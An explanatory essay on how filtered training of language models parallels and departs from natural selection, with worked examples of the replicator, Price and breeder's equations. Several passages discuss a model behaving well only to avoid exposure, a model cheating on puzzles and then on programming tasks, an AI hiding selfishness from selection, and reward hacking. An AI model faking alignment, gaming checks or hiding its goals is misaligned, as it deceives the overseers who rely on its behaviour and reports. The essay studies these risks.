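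*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "selected" in a sense close to "persisted". It defines a "cognitive pattern" as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, and counts a pattern as selected when its influence grows. The behavioral selection model tracks that influence through to deployment, when the AI does useful work. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* therefore examines which patterns lead to the actions in training that do most to get those patterns selected.

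An agent that wants lasting influence may do best by refusing a high score. Suppose developers credibly offer a model high reward for harmful behaviour to see whether it accepts. An agent that wants reward on the current episode takes the offer, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. One that wants lasting influence declines and behaves well, because accepting would expose it.

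## Where the comparison with natural selection holds

The terms "survivor" and "selection" come from biology, and much of the mathematics of selection also applies to filtered training. Evolutionary biologists and animal breeders worked out most of it decades before anyone trained a language model on its own outputs.

### Variation, survival and inheritance

Definitions of evolution by natural selection usually list three or four conditions. Their core, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, is a combination of variation, heredity and differences in fitness, the expected contribution of a type to the next generation. Filtered training has all three:

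- Variation: the policy gives different answers to the same prompt. The eight multiplication answers used three methods.
- Differences in fitness: some answers pass and others fail, so they contribute unequally to the training data.
- Heredity: fine-tuning on the survivors makes the next policy's answers resemble them.

An output corresponds to an individual organism, a way of producing outputs to an inherited type, and a round of training to a generation. Selection has no effect unless there is variation, survival that depends on type, and inheritance. If a policy always gives the same answer, there is no variation to select from. If a filter passes a random 80% of all answers, the policy shifts only by chance. If the model's weights never change, nothing is inherited.

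Selection can only work on variation that already exists. Brun and Sun prove that repeatedly imitating successes converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already took. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning, which sometimes improves a model more by selecting among strategies from its pretraining data than by making any strategy better.

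Filtering is closer to animal breeding than to selection in the wild because a developer chooses the pass mark. The same equations cover breeding and natural selection. Karlin and Carmeli (1974), in *Some Population Genetic Models Combining Artificial and Natural Selection Pressures*, applied a breeder's culling and natural selection together to one population.

### The replicator equation

Biologists describe one generation of selection with the discrete replicator equation:

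new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

Relative fitness is fitness divided by mean fitness. A type with a relative fitness of 2 doubles its share, and one with a relative fitness of 1 keeps the same share.

Training on survivors has the same form. An output's fitness is its chance of passing, and the mean fitness is the policy's pass probability P. In the four-output example with a pass mark of 6, B's share therefore grows from 0.3 to 0.3 × 1/0.6 = 0.5. When training weights each output by its score, the score is the fitness. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* describes an action's new probability as the fraction of the total return that the action contributed.

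A rare type can take over through selection if it keeps its advantage for enough generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a trait that starts in one or a few members of a population and spreads through it. Similarly, a strategy that starts at 1% of a policy's outputs can overtake a more common but less reliable one.

Under best-of-n, an output's fitness depends on the rest of the population. Output C has a relative fitness of 1.0 in the first round of best-of-2, so its share does not change. By the second round, better outputs are more common, so C's relative fitness falls to 0.52 even though its score is still 6.

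Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found the same form when users do the filtering. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures per request, and the one the user picks can end up in a dataset that trains a later model. Ferbach and colleagues assume that a user chooses among K pictures with probabilities proportional to e^reward. Each picture's new probability is then its old one times a factor between 0 and K. As K grows, this factor approaches e^reward divided by its average, so e^reward is the fitness.

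### The Price equation

The replicator equation gives the share of each type. In 1970, George Price published an equation for the average of any trait, such as height in animals or length in answers. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it from the definition of an average:

1. The change in the average is the sum of new share × new value, minus the sum of old share × old value.
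2. Split this into the change that comes from shifting shares, with the values held at their old level, and the change in the values themselves, counted at the new shares.
3. The change from shifting shares equals the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. Covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other.

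change in average trait = Cov(relative fitness, trait) + average of (relative fitness × change in trait)

Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. The transmission term matters when offspring differ systematically from their parents. In the four-output example, each output keeps its score from round to round, so if the model imitates the survivors perfectly, the transmission term is zero.

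| Output | Share | Score | Fitness | Share × score × fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 7 | 1 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average or total | | 5.5 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

The covariance of score and fitness is 4.3 − 5.5 × 0.6 = 1.0. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 0.6 gives 1.67, which equals the rise in the average score from 5.5 to 7.17.

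If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes a variance. Ronald Fisher published this case in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. As Grafen (2018) restates it in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the part of the change in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variance from the separate effects of genes. When generations are discrete, this variance is divided by mean fitness. In the example, the variance in passing is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Dividing by the mean of 0.6 gives 0.4, so the pass probability rises by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1.

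In reward-weighted regression, gain and variance are linked in the same way. Russo proves a version of this result for training on successes in tasks that take several choices. At each choice, the relative gain from one round is at least the variance of the available actions' success rates, divided by the square of their average. This ratio equals the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how far the policy moved. A developer can therefore estimate the gain by comparing the old and new models' probabilities, without sampling or checking new outputs. Ferbach and colleagues similarly prove that the average of e^reward rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^reward.

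The theorem is harder to interpret when an output's rivals change between rounds. In the four-output example, a winner of best-of-2 beats a fresh sample from the old policy 65% of the time, compared with 50% for an unselected output. Relative fitness in a two-way contest is twice the chance of winning, so it rises from 1 to 1.3. That gain of 0.3 equals the variance in relative fitness across the old policy's outputs, whose relative fitnesses are 1.9, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.4. In the next round the rivals also come from the improved policy, so the average chance of winning returns to 50%. Grafen resolves this kind of puzzle by counting as natural selection only the change that shifting shares produce under the conditions in which selection acted. The later change in each type's fitness, which here cancels the whole gain, is a separate part of evolution.

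Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to language models that they trained with GRPO. In one experiment, the traits were 15 features inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. A feature might, for example, respond to a particular kind of text. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The changes estimated with the equation correlated with the measured ones at 0.98. Because the equation is true by definition, this agreement confirms that a limited number of samples is enough to estimate its terms, but it does not test a theory of training. Soubki and colleagues say the equation accounts for past changes but does not forecast later ones.

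### The breeder's equation

Breeders often rank their animals by a trait and breed only from those above a cut-off. Geneticists call this truncation selection, and a filter with a pass mark does the same to scores. Breeders predict the result with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the selected parents' average for the trait minus the whole population's average. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h² (the square is part of the symbol), is the proportion of the trait's variation that comes from the separate effects of genes, which parents pass on.

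Suppose a flock's lambs average 40 kg, with a standard deviation of 5 kg, and the breeder keeps only the heaviest 20% for breeding. If the weights follow a bell curve, the selected lambs average 47 kg, so the selection differential S is 7 kg. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation averages 42.1 kg. The selected lambs owed much of their extra weight to good feed or other luck, which their offspring do not inherit.

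Selection (S) and the response to it (R) are separate quantities. Svensson (2023) explains that selection acts within a generation, whatever the genetic basis of a trait, while the response depends on genetic variation. Similarly, in training, the filter selects outputs before any weights change. A developer can calculate S from the survivors' scores, but has to sample from the next model to find R.

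In training, h² is the fraction of the survivors' advantage that reappears in the next model's samples. Perfect imitation in the four-output example gives R = S = 1.67, so h² is 1. The half-trained model described earlier, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, has an average score of 6.3, so R is 0.8 and h² is 0.48. More training on the same survivors would raise h², at least until the model began to memorize them.

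Luck lowers h² even when imitation is perfect, because a model can copy a lucky run's strategy but not its luck. Suppose an agent uses two strategies equally often, and one passes 95% of the time and the other 50%, so 72.5% of its runs pass. Every survivor passed, so S is 27.5 percentage points. A model that copies the survivors' strategies in proportion will use the better one 65.5% of the time and pass 79.5% of the time, so R is 7 points and h² is 0.25. As in genetics, h² is also the proportion of the variance that comes from the inherited part. Here the choice of strategy explains a quarter of the variance in passing, and chance explains the rest. For Russo's two options, with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, h² is 0.0001.

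Fine-tuning results for LLaMA-7B give a rough idea of the size of h². The model answered its training questions correctly in about 53% of attempts, so the correct answers kept for training were 47 points more accurate than the average attempt. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on those answers raised the model's accuracy on new questions by 5.8 points, about an eighth of that gap. This is not a clean measure of h², because the training and test questions differed and the fine-tuning data also included human solutions.

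The gap between S and R can appear in either term of the Price equation, depending on how fitness is defined. If an output's fitness is its share of the survivors, the half-trained model has a selection term of 1.67 and a transmission term of −0.87, because it reproduces the survivors imperfectly. Soubki and colleagues instead define relative fitness as the actual change in an output's probability. The selection term is then 0.8, and the transmission term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text.

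### Hard and soft selection

The geneticist Bruce Wallace introduced the terms hard and soft selection in 1968. An individual's fitness depends on how it compares with a fixed standard under hard selection, and with its competitors under soft selection. Frozen Evolution's *IV.2 All types of selection can exist in two basic forms* gives the example of removing every animal under 30 kg (hard) or the smallest 25% (soft). If every animal gained 10 kg, hard selection would remove fewer of them, while soft selection would still remove a quarter.

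A fixed pass mark resembles hard selection. With a mark of 6, a hundred samples from the four-output policy yield about 60 survivors in the first round and 100 in the second. Best-of-4 resembles soft selection, because a hundred samples always yield 25 survivors, however good or bad they are. *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization* compares soft selection to competition for a limited number of "ecological vacancies", and best-of-n has one vacancy per prompt. A developer can therefore track progress by counting survivors under a fixed mark, but not under best-of-n.

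A cap on survivors per prompt combines hard and soft selection. With 32 samples and a cap of ten, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time yields about three correct answers, and all of them nearly always survive, as under hard selection. A prompt that it solves 90% of the time yields about 29, of which ten survive, so each has about a one-in-three chance. The general formula in *Noncovarying storage effect* works the same way. Under soft selection, the environment fixes the total number of offspring, and each parent receives a share in proportion to its relative fitness. If the developer picks the survivors at random, all correct answers have the same relative fitness, so an answer's chance of surviving depends on the number of correct answers and not on their quality.

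Soft selection is often local. In biology, each patch of habitat may support a fixed number of adults, whatever the quality of the young born there. In training, prompts correspond to patches, and the choice between hard and soft selection affects which methods spread, for example when a policy uses a quick method and a careful method equally often on two prompts.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Careful method's share of survivors |
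|---|---|---|---|
| Quick method passes | 95% | 5% | |
| Careful method passes | 90% | 15% | |
| Every correct answer kept | 90% of survivors | 10% of survivors | 51% |
| One correct answer kept per prompt | 50% of survivors | 50% of survivors | 62% |

Keeping every correct answer barely favours the careful method, since most survivors come from the easy prompt, where it does slightly worse. With one place per prompt, the hard prompt supplies half of the survivors, and the careful method takes three quarters of its places. (The last row assumes that the developer samples each prompt until an answer passes.)

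### Survival and number of offspring

Fitness combines the chance of surviving to reproduce with the number of offspring a survivor leaves. *Population Genetics Meets Ecology* points out that a type can gain the same fitness by having more offspring or by dying less often. In training, passing the filter corresponds to survival, and an output's weight in the training data corresponds to its number of offspring.

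A plain filter selects only through survival, because every survivor enters the data once. Score weighting keeps every output but counts better ones more, so it selects only through offspring. A developer can also combine the two. In the four-output example, dropping D and weighting the survivors by their scores gives A, B and C new shares of 0.23, 0.49 and 0.28. The average score is then 7.42, compared with 7.17 for the filter alone and 6.45 for score weighting alone.

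Keeping one correct answer per prompt instead of all of them changes how many answers survive, but not the relative fitness of the methods on that prompt. Among the eight multiplication answers, the method that split 24 produced three correct answers and the one that split 17 produced one. If the developer keeps all four, the methods have three offspring and one. If the developer keeps one at random, they have 0.75 and 0.25 on average, which is the same three-to-one ratio. The choice affects relative fitness only across prompts, as with the quick and careful methods above.

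### Hitchhiking

A trait can spread without improving fitness. In 1974, John Maynard Smith and John Haigh described how this happens to genes through genetic hitchhiking. When a favourable mutation spreads, neutral variants near it on the chromosome spread too, because offspring tend to inherit neighbouring genes together. Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, limits this by gradually separating the neutral variants from the favourable one.

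The phrase that spread because correct answers happened to contain it more often was a hitchhiker in this sense. How far a hitchhiker spreads over several rounds depends on whether the model learns its link to the feature that helps answers pass. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, a reliable one that passes 90% of the time and an unreliable one that passes 45% of the time. Answers have headings 60% of the time when the model uses the reliable method and 20% of the time when it uses the unreliable one. Headings never affect whether an answer passes. The table assumes that the model always copies the proportions among the answers that pass. In one case it keeps the link between method and headings, and in the other it learns the two separately.

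| Rounds | Reliable method | Answers with headings, link kept | Answers with headings, learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 80% | 52% | 47% |
| 3 | 89% | 56% | 47% |

Headings spread in the first round because they covary with passing. If the model then learns headings and the reliable method separately, headings no longer covary with passing and stop spreading, while the reliable method keeps becoming more common. Separate learning plays the role of recombination. The step-by-step learning that Chang and colleagues assume breaks the links between reasoning steps in the same way.

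Soubki and colleagues simulated this effect with GRPO on a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and some actions also had a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it correlated with high quality and less common when it correlated with low quality.

Soubki and colleagues' experiment with a real language model is less clearly about hitchhiking. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a hint about the answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When 25% were right, which is chance level, or only 10%, wrong hints had almost no effect. They call any trait that spreads without being an explicit target of the reward a hitchhiker.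 But following a hint that is usually right earns reward, so by the geneticists' definition it is itself a favoured trait.

Traits can also appear together because they share a cause. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Recombination cannot separate two traits if the same genes produce both. Fine-tuning may have the same difficulty separating a good method from a bad habit if one tendency in the model produces both.

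To suppress an unwanted trait, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. A developer using a filter could instead reject every answer that has the trait. In the example with headings, this removes 60% of the reliable method's answers but only 20% of the unreliable method's. The two methods then supply equal numbers of survivors, and the reliable one stays at 50%. Removing the hitchhiking trait therefore also stops the reliable method from becoming more common.

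## Where the comparison with natural selection fails

The replicator and Price equations describe how the shares of different types change, whatever the mechanism. In filtered training, the mechanism has little in common with reproduction. Some of the differences don't affect the equations' predictions, but others change how fast a trait spreads, where it spreads, or when the process stops.

### Copying outputs into one set of weights

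An animal that learns a better way to hunt does not have young that are born knowing it. Outputs do not reproduce, but fine-tuning adjusts the model's single set of weights to imitate them, so later outputs can inherit anything in the text, however it got there. In the Hex experiments, the apprentice learned the results of a tree search that its own network could not have matched.

The limits on how much more probable an output can become hold only if the developer trains on the same prompt and text that the policy sampled. Suppose a model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts unaided, but half the time when the prompt contains the answer as a hint. Without the hint, best-of-4 could raise the success rate to at most four in 10,000, and a developer who keeps only correct answers would need about 10,000 samples to find one. With the hint, the developer would need two samples on average.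 If the developer then removes the hint from the prompt before training, as in STaR, a model that imitated the answer perfectly would solve the question every time unaided.

### Passing on data without weights

Methods that restart from the original model each round, such as STaR and ReST-EM, pass on data but not weights, as if each generation were genetically identical to the founders and learned only from its predecessors' writings. This makes no difference to the resulting policy if the model imitates the data perfectly. Otherwise, a skill that doesn't appear in the surviving outputs can fall back to the original model's level in one round, whereas an unused gene can last for many generations.

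To fix the rhyming problem in *Llama 2*, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. This resembles what biologists call oblique transmission, which is inheritance from members of older generations other than one's parents. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less as such borrowing mixes lines of descent. In filtered training, borrowing from earlier rounds also slows selection. Suppose a policy uses two strategies equally often, and one always passes while the other passes half the time. If the developer trains only on the latest survivors, the better strategy's share reaches 89% after three rounds of perfect imitation. If the developer pools the survivors of all rounds in equal numbers, it reaches 77%.

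### Effects on other prompts

Natural selection on one island does not change a separate population on another. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, however, so training on one prompt can change its behaviour on all of them. Suppose a model uses methods X and Y equally often on two kinds of prompt. The table shows the effect of one round of training if the model learns a separate habit for each kind, and if it learns a single habit for both.

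| | Prompts of kind 1 | Prompts of kind 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X passes | 100% | 20% |
| Y passes | 50% | 50% |
| Share of X after one round, separate habits | 67% | 29% |
| Share of X after one round, one habit | 55% | 55% |

If the model has a single habit for both kinds of prompt, X spreads even on the kind where it usually fails. After many rounds the model always uses X, and its pass rate on those prompts has fallen from 35% to 20%, although its average over both kinds has risen from 55% to 60%. Applying the replicator equation to each prompt separately would predict that X becomes rarer on the prompts where it usually fails and that the pass rate there rises.

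Real models fall somewhere in between. For example, the model that learned to cheat on Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles also cheated more often on ordinary programming problems.

### Sampling in place of mutation

Mutations are rare copying errors. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most one per ten billion base pairs copied in plant and animal cells. Model outputs vary far more, because each one is a new sample from the policy, and the variation is much less random, because the policy reflects everything the model has learned. But as training narrows the policy, its outputs vary less and the filter has less to select from, so filtered training can stall. Evolution would continue slowly even in a uniform population, because mutations would keep occurring at the same rate.

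Mutation can also restore what selection has removed. Light-coloured peppered moths were the norm in England until soot blackened the cities and dark moths became harder for birds to see. When the air cleared, the light ones became common again, as Kaj Sotala recounts in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023). Had they died out, a mutation could eventually have produced them again. A model that perfectly imitates its filtered training data never again writes an output that the filter has removed, even if the developer later changes the filter to favour it. Unlike a breeder, though, the developer can go back to the saved original weights and start again.

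### An end point

Under a fixed pass mark, selection ends when every output passes, but selection in a wild population has no such end point. The population's average relative fitness is always 1, and its competitors and surroundings keep changing. According to a textbook that Sotala quotes, changing environments and harmful mutations continually offset the gains from selection.

Competition can even lower a population's fitness. In an example Sotala takes from the same textbook, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Once every plant is a tree, they shade each other, and each produces less fruit than the bushes did because it has to maintain a trunk. Outputs also compete under best-of-n, but selection stops once they all tie for the top score. Under a fixed filter, outputs don't compete, and once they all pass, the developer has to raise the passing score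 or add harder prompts to start selection again.

### A filter with a designer

As in breeding, a person decides what passes a filter. This changes which traits spread, but not the equations. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition among AI systems meets the conditions for natural selection and will therefore favour selfish systems that seek dominance. Boudry and Friederich reply that this follows only if the selection is blind. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing.

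They count something as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, which makes current AI systems domesticated. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could likewise select the most lethal AI. Controlling reproduction also does not guarantee that breeders get what they want. As Darwin remarked, they can select only for traits they can observe, and a filter has the same limit.

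The philosophers also consider an AI that understands the selection criteria and hides its selfishness. They answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a sound reply to Hendrycks's argument about gradual evolution, but it leaves open whether training could produce such an AI in some other way. The philosophers agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources would be dangerous.

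### What is selected

Biologists have long argued over whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. In training, it could act on at least three things: an output, a disposition in the model to produce a certain kind of output, or a whole model that a developer chooses to release.

The filter accepts or rejects outputs, but outputs are short-lived. Richard Dawkins similarly argued for treating genes rather than organisms as the unit of selection, because copies of a gene last for many generations while an organism lasts for only one. By that standard, the unit of selection in training is a disposition, at least when the developer keeps training the same weights. If the developer restarts training, the disposition has to form again from the data.

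For many predictions, it doesn't matter whether we treat outputs or dispositions as the things being selected, because a disposition's fitness is the average fitness of the outputs it produces. In the multiplication example, counting outputs and counting methods give the same new shares. The choice matters when two dispositions produce identical answers on the training prompts and different ones elsewhere. Both pass the filter at the same rate, whatever they would do after release.

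Separately from filtering outputs, a developer may train several versions of a model and release the one that does best on benchmarks, cost and safety tests. The developer keeps all of that version's weights, so this choice can favour a tendency that the filter never selected for.

### Selection among whole learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* how much this extra layer can change. They studied cases where an algorithm can improve its results by changing the data it will face later. A news recommender, for instance, could predict clicks better by learning its users' interests or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would tend to learn the behaviour it favours given enough capacity and training.

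In one setup, population-based training trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the weights and settings of the worst-performing 20% with copies from the best 20%. It then slightly changes every learner's settings, such as the learning rate. Because it copies whole learners, this process is closer to natural selection than filtering outputs is.

One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move.

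| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. Krueger and colleagues trained each agent to maximize only the current reward, and without population-based training the agents almost always learned to defect, as intended. When population-based training was used with a large population, they often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common when the copying happened at shorter intervals.

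The incentive appeared even when the interval was a single round, so longer-term planning by the outer process cannot be the only cause. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too. A steady cooperator earns 0 per round and a steady defector earns −0.5, so the comparison favours the cooperator. Q-learning, a simple learning method, can pick up the same correlation with no selection among learners. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

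Training inside each learner favours defection, while selection among learners favours cooperation, because the two processes measure payoff over different periods. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers the payoff by 0.5 over one round but raises it by 0.5 over two. This fits the philosopher Bourrat's argument in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* that such levels are different perspectives on one process, once fitness is measured over the same period and in the same environment. On his account, the game does not show two levels of selection in conflict.

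Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although it still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one round. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also shifted users' interests faster and further, and only learners with an accuracy above 60% showed the extra shift. The simulated users were built to change in response to recommendations, so these results show that selection can speed up such a shift but not how large the shift would be on a real service.

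A filter that scores each output separately resembles training within a single learner, and it gives an output no credit for making later outputs more likely to pass. Choosing among whole models by their results at the end of training does give such credit, but choosing once among a few models is a much weaker process than repeatedly copying the winners.

### Whether natural selection maximizes fitness

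Even if filtered training resembled evolution in every other respect, it would be unclear whether it should produce a model that aims at fitness, because biologists disagree about whether evolution maximizes fitness. Ecologists often assume it does, while most population geneticists doubt it. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Birch separates four claims that are all called fitness maximization.

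| | When the population has settled | While it is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | A population is stable exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | A population is stable exactly when every organism has the fittest feasible form | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

All four claims have counterexamples. The claims about mean fitness hold in simple models with a single gene, random mating, and fitness that depends only on the chance of survival and not on how common each type is. In 1964 the mathematician Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls. Offspring inherit new combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm a child. When fitness depends on how common each type is, mean fitness seldom settles at a maximum and can even settle at a minimum.

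Sickle-cell anaemia is a problem for the claims about individuals. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, and people with two copies get the disease. If everyone in a population had one copy, they would all have the fittest form, yet a quarter of the next generation would have two copies and another quarter none.

Birch considers two attempts to rescue the idea that natural selection maximizes fitness. In the first, Grafen reads Fisher's fundamental theorem as describing the effect of natural selection alone. Birch disagrees, because selection also changes how much each gene contributes to fitness, and the theorem leaves this out. The second is Grafen's own set of proofs linking changes in gene frequency to optimal behaviour. Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they describe stable populations, since a population in which everyone has one sickle-cell gene satisfies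 Grafen's condition and is unstable. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

By that standard, filtered training with a fixed mark is better described as maximizing something than most wild populations are. An output's chance of passing doesn't depend on its rivals, and expectation-maximization guarantees that the average pass probability won't fall if fine-tuning lowers the loss and survivors are unlimited. The policy can still stop short of the maximum, as in Chang and colleagues' analysis of a model that guesses at two steps, although a slight edge on either step would start it improving again. Best-of-n has no such guarantee for the average score. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky option, the risky one spread while the average score fell.

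### Executing adaptations

Even a process that maximizes fitness need not produce organisms that try to maximize it. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, called organisms "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers". They argued, in a passage quoted on the wiki page *Adaptation Executors*, that selection cannot tailor an individual organism's behaviour to its particular situation and can only spread traits that worked in the past. An essay on the site Read the Sequences gives the example of human taste, which suited a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but which people now apply to cheap chocolate.

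A filter only makes methods that passed on old prompts more common. It never adjusts an answer to a new prompt. A model that learned to split 24 into 20 and 4 may keep doing so on problems where another method is better, without aiming to pass the filter.

However, an organism can both execute adaptations and pursue a goal. A chess program executes instructions that make it search for the best position it can reach. Likewise, some of the adaptations that selection spreads could be goals, and one of those goals could be close to fitness.

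### Fitness as a measure or a target

The distinction matters for a well-known argument about AI, which *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on their genes, directly or by helping relatives), but humans pursue other things. Training an AI for a goal may likewise not give it that goal. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* treats it as uncontroversial that people regularly trade fitness off against other values, but as more debatable that an AI which valued goodness only as much as humans value their fitness would not produce a particularly good future.

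Sotala rejects the argument's starting point because he thinks fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not selection's target. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for light colour. Out of 100 moths, the breeder lets all 36 with two "light" genes breed, along with three quarters of the 48 with one and half of the 16 with none. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each light gene leaves 45 copies on average and each dark gene 32.5. The light gene is fitter, but the breeder chose moths by colour without considering fitness, and the dark gene would have been fitter if he had chosen dark moths. Steven Kimbrough's *The Concepts of Fitness and Selection in Evolutionary Biology* (1980) reaches a similar conclusion about four definitions of fitness, and adds that this is why the basic theory of evolution can do without the word.

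Sotala argues that evolution selected humans for many particular desires, including the desire for children, and that humans still have those desires. Foragers limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before contraception, so contraception did not suddenly break a link between sex and offspring. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained on one unchanging criterion would keep to it, though he is wary of arguing from evolution at all.

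In a comment on Sotala's essay, leogao agrees that calling fitness the objective is sloppy, but distinguishes Sotala's breeder from nature. The breeder chooses a colour and picks which moths survive to get it. In nature, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and the moths' colour changes as a result, so survival and reproduction are closer to the target than any colour is. He also denies that a changing criterion sets evolution apart from machine learning, because when a Go program trains against copies of itself, a tactic may earn reward only until its opponents learn to counter it.

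Sotala's main point is that an old drive can have new consequences. In the exchange *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, he argues that this is especially true of abstract drives such as curiosity, which leave people to work out for themselves what to do. For most of human history nobody eradicated a disease, and then people with the same drives as their ancestors eradicated smallpox. Sotala accepts that a trained goal may lead to different behaviour in new circumstances, but objects to the stronger claim that evolution shows the behaviour will become unrecognizable. leogao replies that the argument needs only the weaker claim. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the example itself, arguing that humans are an enormous success when measured by the number of copies of their genes.

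Another commenter in the exchange offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Selection favours long fur in animals living somewhere cold, and short fur after they move somewhere warm. Throughout, it also favours the rule "long fur if cold, otherwise short", and fitness itself. Selection favours every rule that gives the same results in the circumstances that arise, and which one evolves depends on which is simplest to build.

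By leogao's test, passing the filter is the target, at least when the pass mark is fixed, because the developer sets the check first and the successful methods follow from it. An output's share of the next training set only measures the result. But the commenter's point also applies. As long as the verifier makes no mistakes, models that aim at correct answers, at passing, or at a share of the training data may all write the same outputs, in which case the filter favours all three equally.

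## Whether filtering would produce a model that seeks selection

A model whose outputs pass a filter may be aiming to pass it, or may only have learned the patterns in outputs that passed before. Selection has shaped the model in both cases, but it is the model's goal only in the first.

A model that wants correct answers and a model that wants to pass the filter would behave differently if the answer key contained a mistake. Suppose the key lists 418 as the answer to 17 × 24, and both models can see it. The first writes 408 and fails, while the second writes 418 and passes. Most training prompts contain no such conflict, so a developer can't tell from the pass rate which kind of model training has produced.

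### Reward as a cause and as a goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people confuse what reward does with what a trained agent seeks. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, but it carries over to filtering with a pass/fail score because the first training update is the same on average.

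Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, which were about rubbish, bins and how to grip things. Thoughts about the button played no part, so training doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no trained urge to press it. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about buttons instead of rubbish.

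Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it. Turner's counterexample is humans, whom evolution selected for genetic fitness but who don't generally seek it. Turner adds that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only at a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

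Filtering gives a model even less basis for forming a goal about reward than reinforcement learning does. The fine-tuning step receives only prompts and answers, so the weights would end up the same if a person had written those answers by hand. The two methods are more similar than this suggests, because reinforcement learning doesn't normally give the model its reward as an input either. It uses the reward only to scale the change that the training program makes to the weights. With filtering, the size of the reward doesn't affect the update once an answer has passed.

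The 2022 argument is weakest in assuming that an agent has no thoughts about reward early in training. That may be true of a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, exams and graders before anyone filters its outputs. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked this, and that training could strengthen a model's existing thoughts about reward. He still doubts that ordinary reinforcement learning will turn a model into a reward optimizer.

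### How a filtered model could learn about its filter

The scores never enter the text, so a filtered model has to learn about selection some other way, such as from ordinary training text. Anthropic has studied whether documents that merely discuss reward hacking (getting a high reward in a way that goes against the intent of a request) make a model more likely to do it. Its researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, in which a model's behaviour changes because of facts that the prompt doesn't mention.

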